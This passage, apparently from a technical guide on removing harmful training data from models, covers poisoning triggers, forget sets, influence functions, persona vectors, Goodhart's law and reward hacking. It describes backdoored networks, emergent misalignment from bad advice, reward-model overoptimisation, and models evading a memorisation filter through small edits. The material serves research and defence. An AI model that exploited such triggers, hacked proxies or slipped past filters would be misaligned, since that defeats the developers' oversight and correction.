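The same behaviour can belong in different rows for different models. For example, if the people who compared answers usually preferred the flattering one, flattery is frequent and rewarded, and the pairs in which a blunt answer won should be protected. If a few odd documents caused a model to flatter only users who mention one obscure product, those documents may well have high memorisation scores and belong in the forget set.

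## Using a few known bad examples to find the rest

Suppose people have checked a random 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs in a larger version of the cat collection and found 50 wrong labels. The developer can then expect about 500 wrong labels in total, with about 450 still to find. She can also use the 50 confirmed errors to test her difficulty score before relying on it. If 40 of them are among the hardest tenth of the photographs, that tenth probably contains about 400 errors, or roughly one in every 12 photographs, compared with one in 100 overall. If only five are in that tenth, the score finds errors no better than chance.

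This works only because the checkers picked photographs at random. If they had found the 50 errors by working down the difficulty ranking, all 50 would be among the hardest photographs, wherever the other errors were.

A removal method may also be able to generalise from confirmed examples to bad examples that nobody has found. Alternatively, the developer can use the confirmed examples to search the training data for others that affect the model in the same way.

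### Removing bad data when most of it is still hidden

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested whether removal methods generalise like this. In their scenario, a developer has found a random part of the corrupted data and wants to undo the effect of all of it, so the task is unlearning rather than untraining.

They corrupted image collections in two ways. For poisoning, they turned a few pixels white in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training photographs, 1% of the total, and gave all 500 the same label. A network trained on the collection gives that label to any photograph with the white pixels, known as a trigger. For confusion, they relabelled half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats. They gave each removal method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted photographs as its forget set.

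The reference for untraining is retraining from scratch without the forget set. Even this did not help against the trigger until the forget set contained more than 80% of the poisoned photographs. At 80%, the 100 poisoned photographs left in the training data were enough to teach the network the trigger again. Retraining helped steadily more against the swapped labels as the forget set grew.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) removed the trigger's effect when given only 10% of the poisoned photographs. It estimates how much each weight matters for the forget set relative to the rest of the data, and shrinks the weights with the highest ratio. This took under two minutes, while retraining took 50. But SSD lowered accuracy on other photographs by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and it did nothing to counter the effect of the swapped labels.

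Goel and colleagues looked at the ratios to see why. In the poisoned network, a few weights mattered up to 800 times as much for the forget set as for the rest, so SSD could shrink those weights in particular. No ratio reached 200 in the network with swapped labels, where the confusion seemed to be spread over many weights.

*Potion* (2024) reduces the damage by shrinking a few weights at a time and stopping once the network no longer gives the wrong labels. In tests based on Goel and colleagues' poisoning experiment, it undid 93.7% of the poisoning and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while SSD undid 87.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

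The number of possible labels also matters. Scrub, a method that pushes the model away from its original answers on the forget set, worked well on tissue scans with only two labels, even when most of the poisoned scans were still unknown. If "cancer" is wrong, "no cancer" must be right, so pushing the model away from one pushes it toward the other. With ten classes, pushing it away from "dog" doesn't determine which of the other nine labels is correct.

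### Redirecting corruption into spare neurons

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute this pattern to the regularity of the corruption, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Photographs that share a trigger and a label are highly regular, cats and dogs with swapped labels are less so, and examples with random wrong labels are hardly regular at all. The researchers suggest measuring regularity with the consistency score, using models trained on varying numbers of the other corrupted examples.

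Undiscovered bad examples do more harm during further training when the corruption is regular. A few remaining photographs with the trigger can teach the network to mislabel every photograph that has it, whereas a few random wrong labels affect little beyond those photographs. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which still contains the undiscovered examples, can therefore bring a regular corruption back. But methods that avoid the retain set, such as SSD and Potion, cannot repair the damage they do to the rest of the network.

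REM lets the network relearn the corruption, but in neurons that the developer then deletes:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to every layer of the trained network.
2. Train the original part of the network away from the wrong labels in the forget set, without using any other data, until it gives fewer than 20% of them.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the forget set. Every example passes through the whole original part, but through only a fifth of the new neurons. All the forget examples share the same fifth, and every other example gets a random fifth of its own. Keep pushing the original part away from the wrong labels.
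4. Delete the new neurons.

The forget examples share their new neurons, so those neurons learn whatever the examples have in common. An undiscovered bad example also passes through about a fifth of these neurons on average. If they already produce the wrong label, training pushes the original part of the model less strongly to learn it.

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in each of three ways and varied the share that the developer had found. Each figure below is the percentage of corrupted training photographs that the network classifies correctly, multiplied by its percentage accuracy on clean test photographs.

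| Corruption | Before removal | 10% found | 50% found | All found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (high regularity) | 13.4 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Two classes swapped (medium) | 36.8 | 41.4 | 62.6 | 74.3 |
| Random wrong labels (low) | 45.0 | 58.0 | 68.3 | 77.2 |

Averaged over all three corruptions and ten discovery rates, REM scored 73.4, raising the error on the forget set scored 55.5, and retraining without the forget set scored 48.5. Potion does very well against triggers but badly against the other corruptions, and it averaged 36.2. Example-tied dropout, which gives each example its own neurons during training, scored 50.1 without any forget set. It got rid of random wrong labels but not the trigger, because the shared neurons learn the trigger like any other pattern.

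These figures are for a network with reduced capacity, which memorises fewer of the wrong labels in the first place. At full capacity, REM still raised the average from 13.8 to 59.7.

The grid also shows when a difficulty score is worth combining with confirmed examples. Difficulty scores find random wrong labels well, so the developer can use one to find more of them before she starts the removal. A trigger is easy to learn, so a difficulty score would probably miss it, but 10% of the examples is enough for REM. The plausible mistakes in the middle row remain a problem, because finding 10% of them raised the result by less than five points and difficulty scores are also worse at detecting them.

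### Choosing the forget set

The developer of a language model may start without any part of a forget set. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) begin with a request such as "stop reproducing this song". They found passages from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus. Their examples of where the lyrics turn up include a computer program that stores them and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich. Some of the relevant text may also be older than the song a developer wants removed. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, so a model can learn those lines from the poem without training on the song's lyrics.

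They compared three ways of searching for a forget set. Two used BM25, a standard keyword search, on different collections of training text, and the third looked for exact matches. As a stress test, they also used the test passages themselves as the forget set, to show what would happen if the search for the target text were perfect.

In each of six models, SimNPO was used to suppress 50 requested songs and books. This method lowers the probability of the text in the forget set. Passages were counted if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 100. The table shows how much this count fell for the requested works, which is the aim, and for other works, which is collateral damage.

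| Model | Keyword search: requested works | Keyword search: other works | Test passages: requested works | Test passages: other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.3% | 38.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 43.1% | 30.8% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 9B | 14.6% | 14.9% | 100% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% | 100% | 82.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.0% | 2.9% | 100% | 72.2% |

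The other two searches gave similar averages. Even with the test passages, the models mostly stopped reciting altogether, and Llama's average score on six general tests fell by 10.4 points. Jha and colleagues suspect that different works depend on some of the same training text. The models may also have learned not to recite in general, since that satisfies the request just as well.

A weak result may be due to the unlearning method rather than the search. On three of the models, the forget sets from the keyword search in the table reduced the requested passages by 10.5% with SimNPO, 32.8% with RMU and 98.2% with a method called UNDIAL, although UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages from other works. The searches also returned different amounts of text, and more text meant more training steps, so the comparison between searches partly reflects how much text each one returned.

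Peleg and colleagues call the two errors under-forgetting, where the target comes back when someone asks in another way, and over-forgetting, where neighbouring knowledge is lost too. In the Challenger test, they asked about each fact directly ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"), in reverse ("Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?") and indirectly, without naming the shuttle.

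After training with one method, NPO, on direct questions only, the model could answer just 16% of direct questions, but it still revealed 96% of the facts under at least one of the three kinds of question. With the finer training set, which also contained reverse questions, this fell to 12%. Neither training set contained indirect questions, so the improvement did not come only from training on the kinds of question used in the test.

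The coarser examples also caused over-forgetting. After training on them with several of the methods, the model could no longer name the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger". The name had occurred only in the forget set, so the model unlearned the word itself. With GradDiff, accuracy on questions about the Challenger shuttle's other history fell from 44% to zero.

More examples of the target don't always help. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tried to make Llama 2 7B forget 21 skills by training it on questions with random answers. The model learned to answer those questions almost at random. On new questions, it also lost the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but it still answered science questions accurately. Using 1,000 examples instead of 100 made little difference.

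Task difficulty did not predict whether forgetting would spread. For example, forgetting spread less on an easy set of science questions than on a harder one. Low confidence in the original answers was a better predictor, though still a weak one. Training on science questions with random answers left science mostly intact but damaged the judgements about sentences. So the developer should keep some confirmed examples out of the forget set and use them to test whether the removal has spread beyond that set.

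### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

A difficulty score shows how the model handles an example, but not what the example teaches it about anything else. Feldman and Zhang's influence of a training photograph on a test photograph measures that directly. Triantafillou and colleagues give a general version from Kulynych and colleagues (2025), called cross-influence, for any two different examples i and j:

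xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, with f trained on D] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, with f trained on D without i]

If i and j were the same example, the influence of i on j would be the memorisation score. Suppose j is a confirmed error, a hairless cat labelled "chair", and i is a similar photograph with an unchecked label. If 30% of networks trained with i classify j as a chair, and 10% of networks trained without i do, the influence is 0.20 and i's label is worth checking. The developer should leave j out of training, because a network that has memorised j's label will give it with or without i.

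For language models, researchers estimate this with influence functions instead of retraining:

influence of example m on behaviour φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here ℓₘ is the model's error on the example, H is the curvature of the error over all the data, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour. The term −H⁻¹∇ℓₘ estimates how the weights would shift if the example counted slightly more in training, and ∇φ converts that shift into a change in behaviour. If a model has a single weight and ∇φ = 2, H = 4 and ∇ℓₘ = −1, the influence is positive, at 0.5, so the example increases the behaviour.

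Such estimates can be poor in deep networks, so Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked theirs by retraining. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Afterwards, about 45% of its answers to 44 varied questions were harmful, although most of the questions had nothing to do with careers. Researchers call this spread from a narrow subject emergent misalignment. The team then removed a fifth of the training examples and trained again. The next table shows the results, averaged over 12 runs for each choice of examples to remove.

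| Fifth of the examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to the same classifier | About 47% |

Neither the model's error on an example, a simple measure of difficulty, nor the example's length predicted the example's effect well. Influence predicted it much better, over its whole range. Training on only the most influential tenth of the examples produced about 20 points more misalignment than training on a random tenth, and training on only the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less.

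Still, removing the most influential fifth lowered harmful answers by only five points. Every example in this dataset was bad advice, and a random 5% of it misaligned the model about as much as the full set. A developer who knows that a whole source is bad should therefore drop all of it, not just its most influential examples. Influence is more useful when she doesn't know which source is responsible.

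She also has to compute influence on her own model. Influence scores correlated at 0.75–0.85 between two runs of the same model, but mostly at only 0.3–0.6 between different models on car advice, and some of the correlations between models on career and educational advice were negative. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made some examples more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

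Influence methods can also start from a bad output instead of a confirmed bad training example. *Delta-Influence* (2024) can find the poisoned training data behind a single affected test example. Retraining without the data it identified removed several kinds of poisoning from image classifiers.

### Scoring examples by a trait

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, need no confirmed training examples at all. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice. Researchers find it by comparing the model's average activations when it shows the trait with those when it does not. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring a training example with prompt x and answer y:

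score = vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, y′ is the answer that the model would have given before training, and a is the vector of activations at one layer. The score measures how far the training answer lies from the model's own answer in the direction of the trait. For example, with two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8), if the training answer is at (2, 3) and the model's own answer is at (1, 1), the score is 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.2. If the model's own answer would have flattered the user as much as the training answer does, the score is close to zero.

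Kowal and colleagues tested a simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on a public collection of conversations written by people, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on the whole collection raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67. It also raised the model's "evil" score, which another model judged on a scale of 0 to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that scored lowest for the trait also gave 67 for instructions, but only 0.8 for evil. Some of that difference in evil scores may come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

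On 1,000 examples, the simple version took 57 seconds. The full formula took 142 seconds because the model has to write its own answers first. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the curvature. At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days, respectively.

The faster method is less reliable when the training data do not resemble the behaviour. In one test, the trait was again evil, but half the training examples were maths solutions with mistakes in them. The simple version sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the full formula became less reliable than influence functions. A maths mistake contains nothing evil for the vector to detect, even if training on many of them changes how the model behaves.

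Influence functions have the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to an answer's wording. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the most influential topics included legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues therefore measured each example's influence on the persona vector instead of on the answer. The most influential topics were then closer to the trait, and included criminality and conspiracy theories. This combination separated good from bad data better than ordinary influence functions on all four of their datasets, but took just as long.

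| Signal | Information needed | Cost | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Training data and a record of training | Little beyond one training run | Isolated errors, mixed with rare correct examples | Bad behaviour that is easy to learn |
| Influence | Bad outputs or confirmed bad examples | About 19 minutes per 1,000 examples, plus the curvature | Examples that push the model towards those outputs | Effects that depend on several examples together |
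| Persona vector | A trait that the model can show on demand | 1–2 minutes per 1,000 examples | Examples that express the trait | Examples that cause the trait without expressing it |

A developer looking for training data that teach manipulation could score all of her million examples with a persona vector, then compute influence for only the top 10,000, which would take about three more hours. This would miss any examples that teach manipulation but score low on the vector, so she should also compute influence for a random sample of the rest. Somebody still has to read the shortlist, because a passage from a novel about a con artist and a chatbot answer that flatters a user into buying something could both score high, but only the answer belongs in the forget set.

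## How a proxy fails when it is optimised

If a developer ranks a million training examples by a score and removes the top 10,000, the score may track harm well across the whole collection but badly among the examples removed. Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, which said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

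### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. In its basic model, a regulator can't observe the goal and so accepts only states in which a proxy exceeds some threshold. A developer who removes every photograph with a memorisation score above 0.8 is similarly using a proxy threshold to decide what to keep.

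- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so a high score partly reflects high noise. The photographs with the highest memorisation scores include hairless cats as well as wrong labels.
- Extremal: selection moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Less recitation usually means less memorised text, as long as the model writes normal sentences. A model that answers every question with the word "always" recites nothing either.
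- Causal: the developer's own action breaks the connection. Duplicating a mislabelled cat, for example, lowers its memorisation score but does not correct the model's answer.
- Adversarial: somebody else acts on the proxy. A person who wants to poison the data, and knows that the developer removes difficult examples, can choose a trigger that is easy to learn.

The adversarial variant can occur without malice. A labelling firm that earns a bonus for reducing the number of difficult photographs could relabel the hairless cats as whatever the model already predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

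Removing low-curvature directions from a language model also removed some of its factual knowledge and arithmetic ability. This is a regressional failure, because low curvature marks rarely used abilities as well as memorised text. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable with any inexact measure.

### What a high score is worth

Suppose each of 50,000 training examples has an amount of harm U and an amount of unrelated difficulty N, which might come from showing a rare animal. U and N are independent standard normal variables, so each averages 0 and about two thirds of its values lie between −1 and 1. The developer can measure only P = U + N. The correlation between P and U is 1/√2, or about 0.71, similar to that between the memorisation score and some of the substitutes that take less compute.

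The expected harm of an example with score p is

E[U | P = p] = p · Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(N))

Here both variances are 1, so an example with P = 4 has an expected harm of 2, and the other 2 points come from unrelated difficulty. About 117 of the 50,000 examples score above 4. Their average harm is 2.2, whereas the 117 most harmful examples average 3.1. If N had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the expected harm at P = 4 would be 0.8.

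Noise of this kind makes the selection less efficient, but expected harm keeps rising with the score. Only about one in 430 examples with P = 4 is less harmful than average.

The result is much worse if N occasionally takes extreme values. Suppose that 50 of the examples have an N of 10, perhaps because nothing else in the data resembles them, and the rest are as before. Those 50 get the highest scores, but their average harm is 0, so a developer who removed only them would do no better than by removing 50 examples at random. The next 450 have an average harm of 1.9.

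Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the harm, and the harm has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

E[U | U + N ≥ t] → E[U] as the threshold t grows

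so the strictest selection is no better than a random one. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the harm has no upper limit, expected harm grows without limit instead. *On Goodhart's law* goes further for one case: *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

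Heavy tails are a concern only for scores that have no upper limit, such as a model's error on an example or an estimate of influence. A memorisation score can't exceed 1 and an EL2N score can't exceed about 1.41, so neither can have a heavy tail.

Even when the error has light tails, selecting for higher scores can stop finding more harmful examples if the error depends on the harm. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, harm is standard normal, and the error has a variance of 4 for examples whose harm lies between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of harm, yet nearly all the highest-scoring examples come from the middle range, because a large error there is far more common than extreme harm. As the score threshold rises, the expected harm of the examples that pass it therefore stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it works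 out at 1, because the middle-range examples with harm near 1 need the smallest error to pass. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the problem formally without assuming that the error is independent of the harm.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make the true result worse. They study agents that act step by step and collect rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that an agent following policy π can expect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

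J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

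Those results hold when the robot's choice to clean a room or not is never random. If the robot may also choose at random, hardly any proxy is unhackable. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The simplest version of the proof uses an agent that chooses by lottery, at the start, between the policy that is best on both rewards and the one that is worst on both. Suppose a third policy scores the same on the proxy as a lottery with a 60% chance of picking the best policy, but the same on the true reward as a lottery with only a 40% chance. A lottery with a 50% chance then scores lower than the third policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, and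 then both rewards produce the same ranking.

The result still holds for only the policies that do well on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, but it changes when the set of policies is finite. If the policies in a finite set differ in what they do, there is some unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor treats all policies alike. A developer choosing among ten finished models has a finite set, but the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the one she is using may still be hackable.

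The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Editing a network's weights doesn't fit these assumptions, so the definition applies to removal more easily than the theorems do. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable when excellent policies score badly on it, even though optimising the proxy would be unlikely to find those policies. They add that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking.

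*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and counts one as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the starting policy. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether the edited model could be worse than the one she has. A recitation score is hackable even by this definition if she optimises nothing else, because a model that says only "always" gets a perfect score.

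### A measured curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a true score changes as a proxy is optimised. (This is a different Gao from the one who ranked preference pairs by difficulty.) A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers train language models to write answers that it scores highly. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights, instead of people, to provide the true score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised GPT-3-generation language models against the smaller reward models and scored the answers with the large one.

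In the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. The true score rose, peaked and fell, following the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 lowers the true score to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve had the same general shape but followed d(α − β log d).

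If normally distributed noise were the only problem, the true score would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell less. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than guessing. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to the original. The penalty made training settle earlier, but it did not raise the true score at any given distance from the original.

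Collecting fresh labels is a partial remedy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the true score after reinforcement learning. The calculation rests on simplifying assumptions that they did not test, and the extra rounds would not reduce regressional losses.

Kwa and colleagues later showed that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose that one answer in a million gets a reward of 10,000 because of an error in the reward model. If training makes such answers appear once in a thousand times, the average reward rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006. By comparison, picking the best of 150 answers produces a divergence of 4. The penalty hardly discourages a change that brings no real improvement. A bounded reward would prevent this, but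 capping the reward causes other problems when extreme values are real, as with a trading program's losses.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's rewards, for example, were approximately normally distributed across 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. But Gao and colleagues had seen the true score fall, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, because whatever earns an undeserved reward also tends to make the answer worse. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

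Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting is a special case of the same problem. The proxy is the score on the training examples, and the goal includes doing well on new ones.

### Removing the most exposed examples exposes others

A photograph's memorisation score depends on the other photographs in the training data, so removing some changes the scores of the rest. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters for privacy. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran a membership inference attack on each network to find the attack's success rate for every photograph. They then removed the 5,000 photographs on which the attack succeeded most often, trained new networks on the rest and repeated the attack.

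The table shows how many training photographs the attack identified when it was allowed to accuse one in 10,000 of the others wrongly.

| Photographs attacked | Identified |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed ones, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the removal | 0.6% |

If removing the exposed photographs had not affected the others, the attack should have identified 0.1% of the remaining ones. It identified six times as many. Carlini and colleagues compare this to an onion, because removing the outer layer of unusual photographs reveals another layer.

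They ruled out several explanations. Measurement noise was negligible, because two independent sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photographs. The smaller dataset was not the cause, since removing 5,000 random photographs left the attack about as successful as before. They also tested whether the network had used the freed capacity to memorise other photographs. They filled the gap with 5,000 unrelated photographs that had random labels, and the remaining CIFAR-10 photographs were no safer.

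The effect was local. For ten photographs that had become much more exposed, removing all 5,000 raised the attack's advantage over guessing from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 training photographs that most influenced each one produced more than half of that increase. If a collection contains photographs of two hairless cats, each helps the network recognise the other. Once the developer removes one, the network can recognise the other only by memorising it.

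A better removal method would not help, because retraining from scratch without the 5,000 photographs is already perfect untraining. Removing photographs gradually did not help either. Carlini and colleagues got almost the same result when they removed 100 at a time and recomputed the scores after each of the 50 steps.

Deleting one person's data can make somebody else's easier to identify. An attacker could exploit this by requesting the deletion of examples that protect a particular target. A developer who removes highly memorised photographs to get rid of wrong labels will find another set of highly memorised photographs after each removal, probably with fewer wrong labels and more pictures that are rare but valid.

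### Near copies and paraphrases

Exact recitation is easy to reduce. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reduced it as far as possible with a filter that runs while the model is writing. Before each token is added, the filter checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If it would, the model has to choose another token. To save memory, the version used in their experiments stored only runs that occur at least ten times.

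A model can get past such a filter by changing every tenth token, which leaves 45 of 50 tokens correct. The models made similar changes without being prompted to evade the filter. They misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued with the memorised text.

Ippolito and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the first 50 tokens of training passages and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original. They measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in short runs of words. The filter greatly reduced copying of the passages the models had memorised best, but average similarity stayed at about 0.6 for every model size. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the original.

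Without the filter, up to twice as many outputs counted as memorised when the test was a BLEU score above 0.75 rather than an exact copy. Ippolito and colleagues warn that this threshold both misses some memorised outputs and flags some that are not memorised, so it would be a poor target to optimise next.

Changing the weights can have a similar result. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to forget facts about invented authors. Asked what language one author writes in, the model originally said that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After training with NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a standard measure of overlapping wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both drops would count as success, although the model still disclosed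 the fact.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose a model gives the full original answer 60% of the time, a paraphrase 20% of the time, and answers that name no language the remaining 20%. If training cuts the original answer to 2% and the others keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 49%. The model then still reveals the language in 51% of its answers, compared with 80% before. Li and colleagues found that the real reduction is smaller, because the freed probability goes mainly to answers that were already likely, and those tend to be paraphrases. They call this the squeezing effect.

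NPO seems to have fallen short whether it is meant for untraining or unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues ask whether suppressing one answer and leaving its paraphrases is a failure of NPO, since nobody has settled which of the two the method is for. That result might be acceptable for untraining. But the reference for untraining is a model retrained without the forget set, and when Li and colleagues trained one, its answers resembled the originals much less than NPO's did.

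The proposed remedy is to suppress the model's own most likely answers along with the original one. One version samples confident answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. In a test on dangerous knowledge, this version reduced accuracy on biology questions from 64% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58% to 54%. NPO reduced biology accuracy to 27%, but general knowledge fell to 44%. In the test on invented authors, the new method beat NPO by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, and that scale includes one of the measures that had been misleading.

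Repeated sampling can reveal knowledge that remains after unlearning. If a fact appears in 5% of a model's answers, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that unlearned language models still disclose the material they were meant to lose when their answers are sampled at random.

### Limiting the pressure

An imperfect proxy can still be worth acting on if the developer doesn't optimise it too hard. With normally distributed noise, an example that scores 4 has an expected harm of 2, compared with 0 for a random one. In the experiments with reward models, the true score rose before it fell. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that optimising too hard leads outside the range in which the correlation held, and that typical outputs avoid this extremal variant.

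A developer can therefore do better by not taking the very highest scores. In the example with 50 extreme outliers, the top 50 examples have an average harm of 0, but the top 500 average 1.7. If she has time to check only 50, she would do better to draw them at random from the top 500. Skalse and colleagues list this kind of rule, called a quantilizer, among the alternatives to maximising a reward.

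Several proxies are better than one if their errors differ. In the normal case, averaging two scores with independent errors raises the average harm of the top 117 examples from 2.2 to 2.6. If both scores have the same errors, the average harm stays at 2.2. Most difficulty scores tend to have the same errors, so averaging them would gain little. Combining one difficulty score with a persona vector, or with a person who looks at the labels, would be more useful.

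Small steps reduce the damage only if the developer checks something other than the proxy between steps. The 50 small removals from CIFAR-10 worked no better than a single large one because every step relied on the same score.

She also needs a rule for when to stop, which should usually be before the score reaches its lowest possible value. In untraining, she should stop when accuracy on the forget set matches that of a model retrained without it. In unlearning, she can stop when a measure of the behaviour itself no longer improves, or when an ability she wants to keep starts to decline. She should choose that measure and its limits in advance. If she tries a hundred settings and keeps the one that does best on the measure, she has optimised it too.

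## Testing a proxy before and after a removal

A proxy that worked on somebody else's data can fail on the developer's own, so she should test it before changing the model, run controls alongside the removal, and judge the finished model by measures she did not use to make it.

Suppose she has 10,000 photographs and flags the hardest 500 as suspected label errors. In this invented example, the following is true, though she does not know it yet.

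| | In the whole collection | Among the hardest 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 200 | 160 |
| Rare, with a correct label | 800 | 300 |
| Typical | 9,000 | 40 |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, here 160/500 = 32%. Recall is the share of all bad examples that the proxy flags, here 160/200 = 80%. She also needs to know how much good material the proxy flags. If she deleted everything it flagged, she would lose 300 of the 800 rare photographs, or 37.5%.

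Wrong labels are 16 times as common among the flagged photographs as in the whole collection, where the error rate is 2%. The proxy is very useful for deciding which photographs to look at, but deleting every photograph it flags would do a lot of damage.

### Checking samples by hand

The developer estimates the proxy's precision by checking 100 random flagged photographs. This sample contains none of the errors that the proxy missed, so she also checks 500 random photographs from the whole collection to estimate recall.

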